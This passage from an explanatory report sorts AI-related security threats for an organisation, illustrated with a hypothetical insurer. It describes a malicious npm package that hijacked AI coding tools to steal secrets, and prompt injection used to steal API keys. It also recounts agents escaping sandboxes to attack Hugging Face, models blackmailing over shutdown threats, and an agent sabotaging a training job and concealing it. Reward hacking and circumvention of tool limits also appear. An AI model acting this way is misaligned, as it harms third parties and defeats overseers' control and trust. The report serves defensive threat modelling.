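| An intruder spreads within hours | Credentials that expire quickly and monitoring at night | Security operations |
| Encryption becomes weak | Migration to new standards | IT and purchasing |

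All of these controls existed before generative AI, which supports the six agencies' case for using established programmes. But the controls have to work faster and more consistently when attackers use AI. A monthly patching cycle or a call-back rule that directors can waive may have been adequate when attacks took longer to prepare.

### What refusing AI gives up

Some companies and governments that warn about AI-assisted attacks also want defenders to use AI. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large volume of data from its 2025 espionage investigation, and recommends trying AI for detecting threats, assessing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged leaders to use AI deliberately to strengthen defence, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Two months later OpenAI,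 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The signatories argued that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

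Many of the signatories sell AI, so they have a commercial reason to recommend it. The argument is still plausible, particularly for sorting alerts, because people have little time to read them all when an attack takes three hours. AI may help less with repairs. Justin Cappos, a cyber security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

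How much a firm loses by refusing AI depends on the task. Calif used AI to find the Java flaw, but even a company that bans AI completely can install Oracle's update. By contrast, nobody outside the insurer is likely to search its in-house code for flaws or watch its internal alerts, so a ban that also covers the security team could leave the insurer worse defended. This is a good reason to exempt security work from the ban, but banning staff chatbots still doesn't cause AI-assisted fraud, and lifting the ban wouldn't stop it.

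### Attackers who use the victim's AI

An organisation's AI policy matters more directly when attackers use the organisation's own AI. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of software build tools, on npm, a registry of downloadable code. Installing one ran a script that collected access tokens and other secrets and looked for the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If the script found one of these tools, it ran the tool with permission requests switched off and prompted it to search the machine for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and other sensitive files. The script then posted the stolen material in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

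A ban on AI coding tools would have removed one part of this attack, but the script could also steal tokens without them. The coding tool was a hijacked agent, and the underlying cause was a compromised software package. A filter that looks for instructions hidden in documents would probably have missed the prompt, because the prompt reached the tool the same way a developer's request does. Organisations would be better protected if they waited before installing new package versions, blocked packages from running scripts on installation, and limited which files a coding tool can open.

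Other malware doesn't need the victim to have any AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes AI-enabled malware in active use that changes its behaviour while it runs. Such malware can contact a model over the internet through the attacker's account.

Attackers also steal AI accounts to use elsewhere. An API key is a secret code that lets a company's software use a paid AI service. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected ShinyHunters affiliates using one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stolen key gives an attacker something to sell, computing power at the victim's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Another criminal used prompt injection to get such keys from a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, then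 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. That incident belongs in two classes because the vendor needed protection against planted instructions and the later targets faced an attacker with AI.

Blocking chatbots on staff laptops would not protect the key that the insurer's claims assistant uses. Anthropic advises organisations to guard AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems. For the insurer, that would mean keeping the key out of any code it publishes, setting a spending limit and replacing the key as soon as its use looks unusual.

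## AI agents as insiders

The insurer's coding agent switched off a security check to get a release out, though nobody had planted text for it to read or stolen its key. Some people call an agent that does this an insider, because it does harm with access the organisation gave it. Others would call it a confused deputy or badly configured software. The label affects who investigates and what they ask. An insider-risk team will ask what the agent was trying to do, while a system administrator will ask why it had permission.

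### Insider, deputy or bad configuration

The argument for treating AI agents as insiders starts with their access. After OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Schuett wrote in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) that traditional security controls are not enough for software that can use legitimate credentials and improvise. A login check doesn't keep out an agent that is authorised to be there, as the insurer's coding agent was. Insider-risk programmes also cover honest mistakes, so calling an agent an insider doesn't imply that it meant harm. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that researchers were running agents with the same permissions as employees, and that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, organises its evidence on agents under means, motive and opportunity.

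The term "confused deputy" fits when someone gets an agent to use authority that they lack themselves, as when the employee had the firewall logs cleaned up. It explains little about the coding agent, because the developer was entitled to ask for the release and never asked for the check to be removed.

The best evidence for bad configuration comes from four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cyber security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an evaluation partner's misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public registry of Python code, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts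 to find four models* concludes that no model had decided to break out. That conclusion is close to the six agencies' view that agents mostly inherit the risks of ordinary IT, and the remedy would be to correct the network settings.

Configuration explains how the models could reach real systems, but only partly why they attacked them. When Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised a higher chance of real harm but kept attacking. In a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, staff deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

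Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a failure of operational security in the set-up and to two alignment faults in the models, meaning departures from what their makers want. The faults were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. All of these models were running without their usual cyber safeguards on exercises that called for an attack, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four misconfigured cases is unlikely in ordinary use. The models never tried to hide what they had done, so they are poor examples of a treacherous employee.

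### Motive

Insider-threat programmes designed for people assume that those who do deliberate harm have a motive, that vetting keeps some of them out, that fear of punishment deters others, and that changes in behaviour can give warning. An agent has no debts or resentful former colleagues to investigate. Its closest equivalent to a motive is a goal, which may come from its instructions or training.

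In 2025 Anthropic tested what agents do when something threatens their goals or their continued operation. It gave Claude control of an email account with access to all of a fictional company's messages. Some emails suggested that the company would shut the model down, and others revealed an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post describes one run in which the model threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs of such a scenario, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Trained Claude to Resist Blackmail*. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions. The behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

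Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate to zero through training. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now thinks the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer show it. But a zero on the blackmail test applies only to that kind of situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in new simulated workplaces.

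In one test scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on a model, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro responded by putting a file of zeros where the training program would look for the approved data. The training job finished normally but had none of its intended effect, and the agent reported success. It admitted the switch only when the project lead asked directly whether the job had used the approved data.

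Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised backup once. The other ten models concealed nothing in 200 runs, but many sometimes stopped or altered the job and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

The insider analogy works fairly well here. The agent's objections were in the team's chat history, and a manager who read them could have taken it off the job, as with an employee who had fallen out with the project lead. The analogy works less well in another scenario, where the dishonest party is a founder who is closing down a company, has paid himself $35,000 and wants to mislead the investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet.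 In another, it reported the founder to the lawyer and, after the founder told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the figure. Because the same model assisted a dishonest founder in one run and became an unauthorised whistleblower in the other, a profile of its motives would not have been much help.

Critics object that such scenarios are contrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a similar exercise in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau noted that the scenario was deliberately constructed, which raises questions about the company's incentives and what the findings can prove. The lead researcher replied that the findings still show serious gaps in control and accountability.

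The critics are right about the percentages. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, adjusted the details to suit the models they were testing, and say that 20 runs are too few to rank models. But a contrived test can still show that something is possible, and a similar case has happened outside a laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a code library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him. The insurer can't use these experiments to estimate how often its own agents would act this way, but they are a good reason not to assume that an agent is safe just because nobody is attacking it.

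### Vetting

Employers check a person's history before giving them access. The equivalent for an AI agent is an evaluation before deployment, which is in some ways better than vetting a person. An organisation can give an agent the same opportunity to misuse its access a thousand times, which would be impractical with a job applicant, and the results apply to every copy of the same model in the same set-up.

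A common worry is that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test did not clearly improve its conduct, though the sample is too small for firm conclusions. A test result can also go out of date, because the insurer may later change the agent's instructions or give it new tools.

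Chu (2026) gives a more basic reason to doubt vetting in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The survey, which covers 116 papers, criticises taxonomies that sort threats by type of attack because these labels don't show a designer where to put a control. For example, "adversarial input" can mean either a string of characters computed to defeat the model's training or a poisoned document in the agent's memory, but only the poisoned document calls for a control on memory.

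Chu sorts threats instead by seven layers of an agent, from the model itself up to governance, and by how long the harm takes to appear:

- T1: the harm comes in the same call to the model as the malicious input.
- T2: it comes later in the same session.
- T3: it comes in a later session, through something the agent stored in memory.
- T4: no session boundary limits the delay. In the "dormant" form, someone has planted a behaviour during training and it waits for a trigger. In the "drift" form, nobody has planted anything, and harmful behaviour builds up through exposure to a biased environment.

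Drift is the closest match in the survey to the insider agent, or "agentic insider threat". It doesn't fit properly in a list of attack types because it may not involve an attack. It doesn't fit perfectly in Chu's scheme either, since the four classes are defined by the time between the arrival of an attacker's payload and the harm, and drift has no payload.

According to Chu, only monitoring across hundreds of sessions can detect drift, and an exhaustive search for dormant triggers before deployment is computationally intractable. Evaluation before deployment can't find drift by definition, because drift is behaviour that develops during use. That definition excludes an agent that would misbehave on its first day, as the insurer's coding agent might have done in a realistic test. The claim about dormant behaviour is only that testers can't try every trigger, and they may still find some.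 Testers could also simulate a long period of use before release, though they would have to guess what the agent will encounter.

The survey also contains a short proof that controls do not transfer between layers. If a control d reads only data from one layer, and an attack a puts its payload only into another, then

Pr[d detects or blocks a] = Pr[baseline]

where the baseline is the chance of detection without d. The proof depends on the payload changing nothing that d reads. That is reasonable for a filter that checks incoming web pages when the fault is in the model's training. But most harm ends in an action, such as a payment or a changed setting, and a limit on the agent's tools can block the action wherever the cause was. The proof is therefore a better argument against relying on one filter than against restricting permissions.

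Chu found little research on slow threats. Of 144 classifications, only 9 fell in the two slowest classes at the three highest layers, which cover groups of agents, suppliers' components and governance. Chu did all the classifying alone, so the count may be slightly off, but the gap is large.

### Deterrence and changes in behaviour

The risk of losing a job or going to prison may deter an employee from stealing data, but an AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose. A developer can train an agent to avoid a behaviour, but training works by changing the model in advance, not through fear of being caught.

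*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to deterrence by example. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, who could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Some experiments changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most also copied one labelled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An organisation therefore can't count on the rejection of one agent's cheat to deter the others. A sterner warning might do more, since rejection is a mild penalty and nobody threatened to remove the agents from the job.

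Monitoring for changes in behaviour has a similar problem. Security teams notice when an accountant starts downloading files at three in the morning because that is unusual for them. Agents routinely work at night and open thousands of files, and a model update can change their behaviour in a day without any misconduct.

An agent's past can still affect what it does next. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. So if the insurer finds that one agent has cheated, it should also check which others saw the work and remove the bad example from any shared record or memory.

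Investigators normally interview a suspected insider, but an interview is not a reliable way to investigate an AI agent. UK AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The agent's explanation is worth recording, but an investigator needs other evidence to tell whether it is a lie or a misunderstanding.

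### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude that involved no attacker. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

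In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records showed the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

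Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The term fits getting past a token or a fee, which resembles an employee borrowing a colleague's pass to finish a job. It fits the police tip less well, because nobody has described a restriction that Claude got around to send it. Claude was instructed to do things on real web pages, and visitors to that page can send in a tip. A loose instruction and a live connection explain most of what happened, though a sensible employee would not have submitted the form.

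*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting off access works regardless of why the model behaves this way, but a business whose agent needs the web can't do the same.

Other organisations can probably learn more from the delay than from the tip. The police had no obvious way to know that an AI agent had filled in the form, so only the company running the agent could have connected the form to it. Keeping records does not guarantee that anyone finds the problem. Anthropic's first search for the earlier break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set containing an incident from January, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case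 as serious. The insurer has far fewer records, but it still needs to assign someone to read them.

### Cheating rates and their limits

The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

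| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so an organisation can reduce this kind of harm a good deal by choosing a different model. It can't do this with an attacker's AI, because the attacker chooses the model.

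UK AISI found a narrower range in its cyber security tests, where cheating means taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Those models are older and the tasks were different, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend.

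Gray Swan's percentage counts runs without weighing the damage, so a cheat that wastes an hour's work counts as much as one that deletes a customer database. The damage at a particular firm depends on the agent's permissions there. The percentage also can't show whether an agent understood the rule it broke, and it doesn't measure sabotage. When Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that its models would sabotage something important, it excluded cheating on coding tests and cases where people's intentional harm was central. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small cheats predict worse conduct when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but a test of ordinary tasks can't confirm it.

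Users complain about more than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier, which could give a report several labels, put 43.4% under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions and 6.0% under reward hacking. It rated 3.4% of the reports severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post when an agent misbehaves than when it works as expected. Still, the reports suggest that an agent that rarely cheats could annoy or harm its users by doing more than they asked.

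### Four causes behind one log entry

Suppose the insurer's log shows that a developer's account switched off a security check on Friday evening. The coding agent uses the same account, so the entry doesn't show whether a person or a program did it. At least four different explanations would fit the entry.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence to look for | Control that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
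| Misaligned goal | The agent had a clear rule to leave the check on, and switched it off to finish the release | It does the same again under an explicit instruction | Remove its permission to change security checks, and consider another model |
| Misunderstood instruction | The developer meant the test website, and the agent changed the live one | It behaves properly once the instruction is clear | Precise instructions, and separate access for test and live systems |
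| Hijacking | A file from outside contained an instruction to switch off the check | The planted text is in the material the agent read | Limits on what the agent can do while it handles outside text |
| Bad advice | The agent wrongly told the developer that the check was obsolete, and the developer switched it off | The advice is in the chat, and the agent took no action itself | A second person approves the change, using a source other than the agent |

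The first two are the hardest to tell apart. Lynch and colleagues look at what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, and how it behaved in similar runs. They treat its written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They also note that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind by editing a transcript to make the real setting clearer. Mythos 5 still carried on attacking, so its mistaken belief in a simulation could not be the whole explanation. The insurer could run a similar test on a copy of its website by repeating the release several times with an explicit instruction to leave the checks on.

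A data exposure at Meta in 2026 belongs in the last row of the table because a person acted on an agent's bad advice. Restricting the agent's tools does not prevent this, since the person causes the exposure using their own access. In insider-risk terms, the person is the careless insider, and the agent is more like a colleague who gave wrong advice confidently. An employer can reasonably require a second approval for any change to who can see customer data. The reviewer shouldn't simply ask the same agent the same question, since it may well give the same wrong answer.

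Before it knows which explanation is true, the insurer can give the coding agent its own account, so that the next log entry at least shows whether the agent or the developer made the change. It can also remove the agent's permission to switch off security checks. This would prevent the first three causes from leading to the same result again, although the developer could still be persuaded to switch the checks off by hand.

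## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in two threat models

The insurer's coding agent harmed only the insurer, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies needed different threat models because OpenAI had to deal with its own agents going wrong, while Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder.

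### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It turned off safeguards that normally block such work to see the most its models could do, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it first admitted responsibility. The agents worked in isolated test environments and were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

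The agents got around both restrictions. On 8 July they reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service, using flaws in the company's software and credentials people had left exposed online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

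Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On 13 July the company locked out the agents that were still active. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

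On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

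The agents' motive took longer to establish. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, but believed an automated scorer would reject those answers as cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

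This account of the motive is less certain than the dates. Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They found no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule it out.

### The sorting questions, asked twice

| Question | OpenAI's answer | Hugging Face's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI took part? | Its own | Another company's |
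| Did anyone intend harm? | No person did | No person did, though Hugging Face could not know this at first |
| What access did the harm need? | The services OpenAI let the agents use, then further access that they took | Exposed credentials and software flaws, which a human intruder could also have used |
| Would the threat remain if the organisation used no AI? | No | Yes |
| Nearest class | Insider agent | AI as attacker's tool |

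Neither class fits the intrusion perfectly. An insider agent does harm with its legitimate access, but OpenAI's agents soon went far beyond theirs. In the "AI as attacker's tool" class, an outsider uses the AI to attack, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face.

### An intruder at Hugging Face

Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. It mistakenly suspected a hostile operator, but the mistake did little harm to its response. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These steps were necessary whether the intrusion came from a criminal, a spy or a test that had gone wrong.

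According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new, and recommends familiar defences such as least privilege and credentials that expire quickly. Some of the flaws were previously unknown, so "mundane" is a slight understatement, but defenders already plan for unknown flaws by limiting how far an intruder can get.

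The motive mattered more after the break-in. A company robbed by criminals has to prepare for a ransom demand or the sale of its data. Hugging Face still had to replace every stolen credential, but agents looking for clues about a test were less likely to demand money later. Hugging Face could also ask the agents' operator for help, which is rarely possible with a criminal gang. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and contributed to Hugging Face's investigation.

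Intent also matters legally. Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US computer-crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped. One reader replied that prosecutors proved intent in the Morris case but would find that harder here, because OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. A threat model built around a deliberate attacker doesn't help settle that question, but Hugging Face didn't need the answer to secure its systems.

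No human intended the attack, but the agents seem to have understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they may not have thought of it as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read a few weeks later are stronger evidence. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined it anyway, though a few refused.

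### An insider at OpenAI

Better defences against outsiders would not have helped OpenAI, because OpenAI itself had given the agents their task, computing power and first access to its systems. The useful controls were limits on what the agents could reach, a way to notice when they went beyond their task, and a person with the authority to stop them.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, removed credentials, blocked the vulnerable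 route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

That response would have been good against an outside attacker who had found one way in. It was less suited to agents that OpenAI was about to restart on the same kind of task. If the insurer found that an employee had secretly made himself an administrator, it would fix the software, but it would also want to know why he did it before letting him back to work. OpenAI's staff did link the June activity to an evaluation, so they had not mistaken their own agents for outsiders. But they repaired the software and left the agents' behaviour for later, partly because the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly" into the usual safety or security incident categories.

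OpenAI's question on 17 July was sensible for a customer to ask, but it suggests that the company wasn't looking for the intruder among its own agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

Many of the agents wrote down what they were doing and why, and OpenAI could read this reasoning, whereas an employer can't read an employee's thoughts. Forrester quotes Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, who argues that a misaligned agent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack", which may be true if investigators see only the commands. OpenAI had software to monitor such reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably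 somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this incident.

One weakness of the insider model here is that insider-risk programmes mostly protect the employer, so they focus on what an insider could steal or damage within the organisation. OpenAI lost no customer data, and the more serious harm was to another company. Forrester recommends that anyone running such tests decide beforehand how to notify outsiders, a step that a programme that covers only the employer's assets could easily omit.

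The insider threat model also tends to cover one insider at a time, but these agents influenced one another. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board. This closely resembles prompt injection because the first agent obeyed text from a party with no authority to give orders. But no outsider wrote the text, so a filter on incoming documents would not have caught it. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

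OpenAI's report recommends least privilege, isolation and strong authentication to everyone, and both companies need all three, but for different reasons. Hugging Face uses them to keep intruders out and limit how far they can spread, while OpenAI needs them to contain its own agents. OpenAI's other changes would be of little use to Hugging Face as the victim of this attack. They include rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible, and pausing a run if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

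### Categories belong to organisations

The same event can therefore belong in different threat categories for different organisations. This one affected more than two. The agents also took over a test application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. That customer suffered an intrusion too, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised. For companies that store data with Hugging Face, the event was a possible breach at a supplier. OpenAI was one of these companies, so it had reason to record the incident twice, once as the operator of the agents and once as a customer.

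The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. That description is fair, but a security manager who enters "autonomous AI attack" in a risk register still has to decide whether the threat is the organisation's own agents or someone else's.

A critic could reply that a scheme has failed if it gives one event two labels, because classification is supposed to settle what a thing is. If the label depends on who is classifying the event, a company can pick whichever label makes it look better, and anyone who adds up incidents from several companies' reports could count this one twice.

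The double counting is a real problem, but it can be fixed by recording the event once and listing a category for each organisation affected. The more general objection is weaker, because one event can properly have different categories for different organisations, just as a shipment is an export for the country that sends it and an import for the country that receives it. A company can't choose its category freely, because the category depends on facts such as who was running the agents. OpenAI, for example, could not honestly classify its own agents as outside attackers. The scheme would be flawed if it gave the same organisation two conflicting labels for the same threat, but it doesn't do that here. The US guidance on control incidents also allows one event to have two labels.

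The critic would have a better case against the definition of AI as attacker's tool. It requires an outsider who uses AI to attack, but the Hugging Face intruder was an outsider's AI that nobody had told to attack. An analyst who asked about intent first, and found that nobody meant any harm, would be left with leakage or an insider agent, and might start checking the permissions of Hugging Face's own agents. Asking first whose AI took part avoids this mistake, but the definition should still be widened to cover such cases.

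There is also a case for a fifth class covering unintended intrusions. These may become more common, since OpenAI expects many other models to reach similar capabilities soon, and Anthropic's models had already entered real companies' systems during misconfigured exercises. A separate class would be useful to a prosecutor or regulator, because the remedy depends on who was responsible and what they intended. It would add very little for a potential victim. Hugging Face would have fixed the same flaws and replaced the same credentials under either label, so a note about intent is enough.

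The insurer is much more likely to be in Hugging Face's position than in OpenAI's. Its agents run with their normal safeguards, and OpenAI found after the incident that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran that test itself, and some risk remains. If the insurer's coding agent used a stray password to enter a repair garage's system, the insurer would have to stop an insider agent and warn the garage, which would have an intruder even if it had never used AI.

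## Where risk frameworks and threat-modelling methods merge the threats

Firms often take the headings for their risk registers from published frameworks. If a framework puts two of the four threats under one heading, a firm may give them one owner and one rating, even though they need different work. Some well-known frameworks combine threats this way, others keep them apart, and a few group them for a good reason.

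### NIST's Information Security risk

The clearest merger is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide usually called the Generative AI Profile. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The ninth, Information Security, combines two threats. AI makes hacking, malware and phishing easier, and AI systems give attackers more to attack because they are vulnerable to prompt injection and data poisoning.

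NIST describes the two separately, as "two primary information security risks", but a firm that copies only the twelve headings gets a single row for both. Suppose the insurer limits what its claims assistant can do after reading a stranger's email, then lowers its Information Security risk rating. That rating also covers attackers' phishing emails, which would be as convincing as before. NIST also links each risk to qualities that a trustworthy AI system should have, including security and resilience for Information Security. Making the claims assistant more resilient is a sensible response to planted text, but the insurer can't control how an attacker's model behaves.

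The profile also splits attackers' use of AI as a tool between two headings. Phishing comes under Information Security, while fraudulent content that impersonates someone comes under Information Integrity, alongside disinformation. The thief who cloned the claims director's voice would therefore come under a different heading from one who emailed the same request, although checking the request by calling a known number would stop both.

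The treatment of leakage is better, because Data Privacy is a separate risk that covers the disclosure of health records and other sensitive data. The adjuster's paste fits there, but source code like Samsung's fits at least as well under Intellectual Property, which includes easier exposure of trade secrets. The same mistake at a chatbot could therefore fall under different headings depending on what the employee pasted.

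None of the twelve risks describes an insider agent. The nearest is Human-AI Configuration, which concerns people who trust an AI system too much or too little. NIST limited the profile to risks that had evidence in July 2024 and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. That was reasonable at the time, but agents that go wrong unprompted are no longer speculative. A firm that treats the list as complete would leave its coding agent out of its threat model.

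NIST suggests in a footnote that the risks could be further grouped into malfunctions, misuse by people and wider effects on society. It lists Information Security only under misuse by people. That fits an attack by a hacker, or by a claimant who plants text, but leaves no obvious place for a security failure that nobody intended. NIST adds that some risks cut across the groups.

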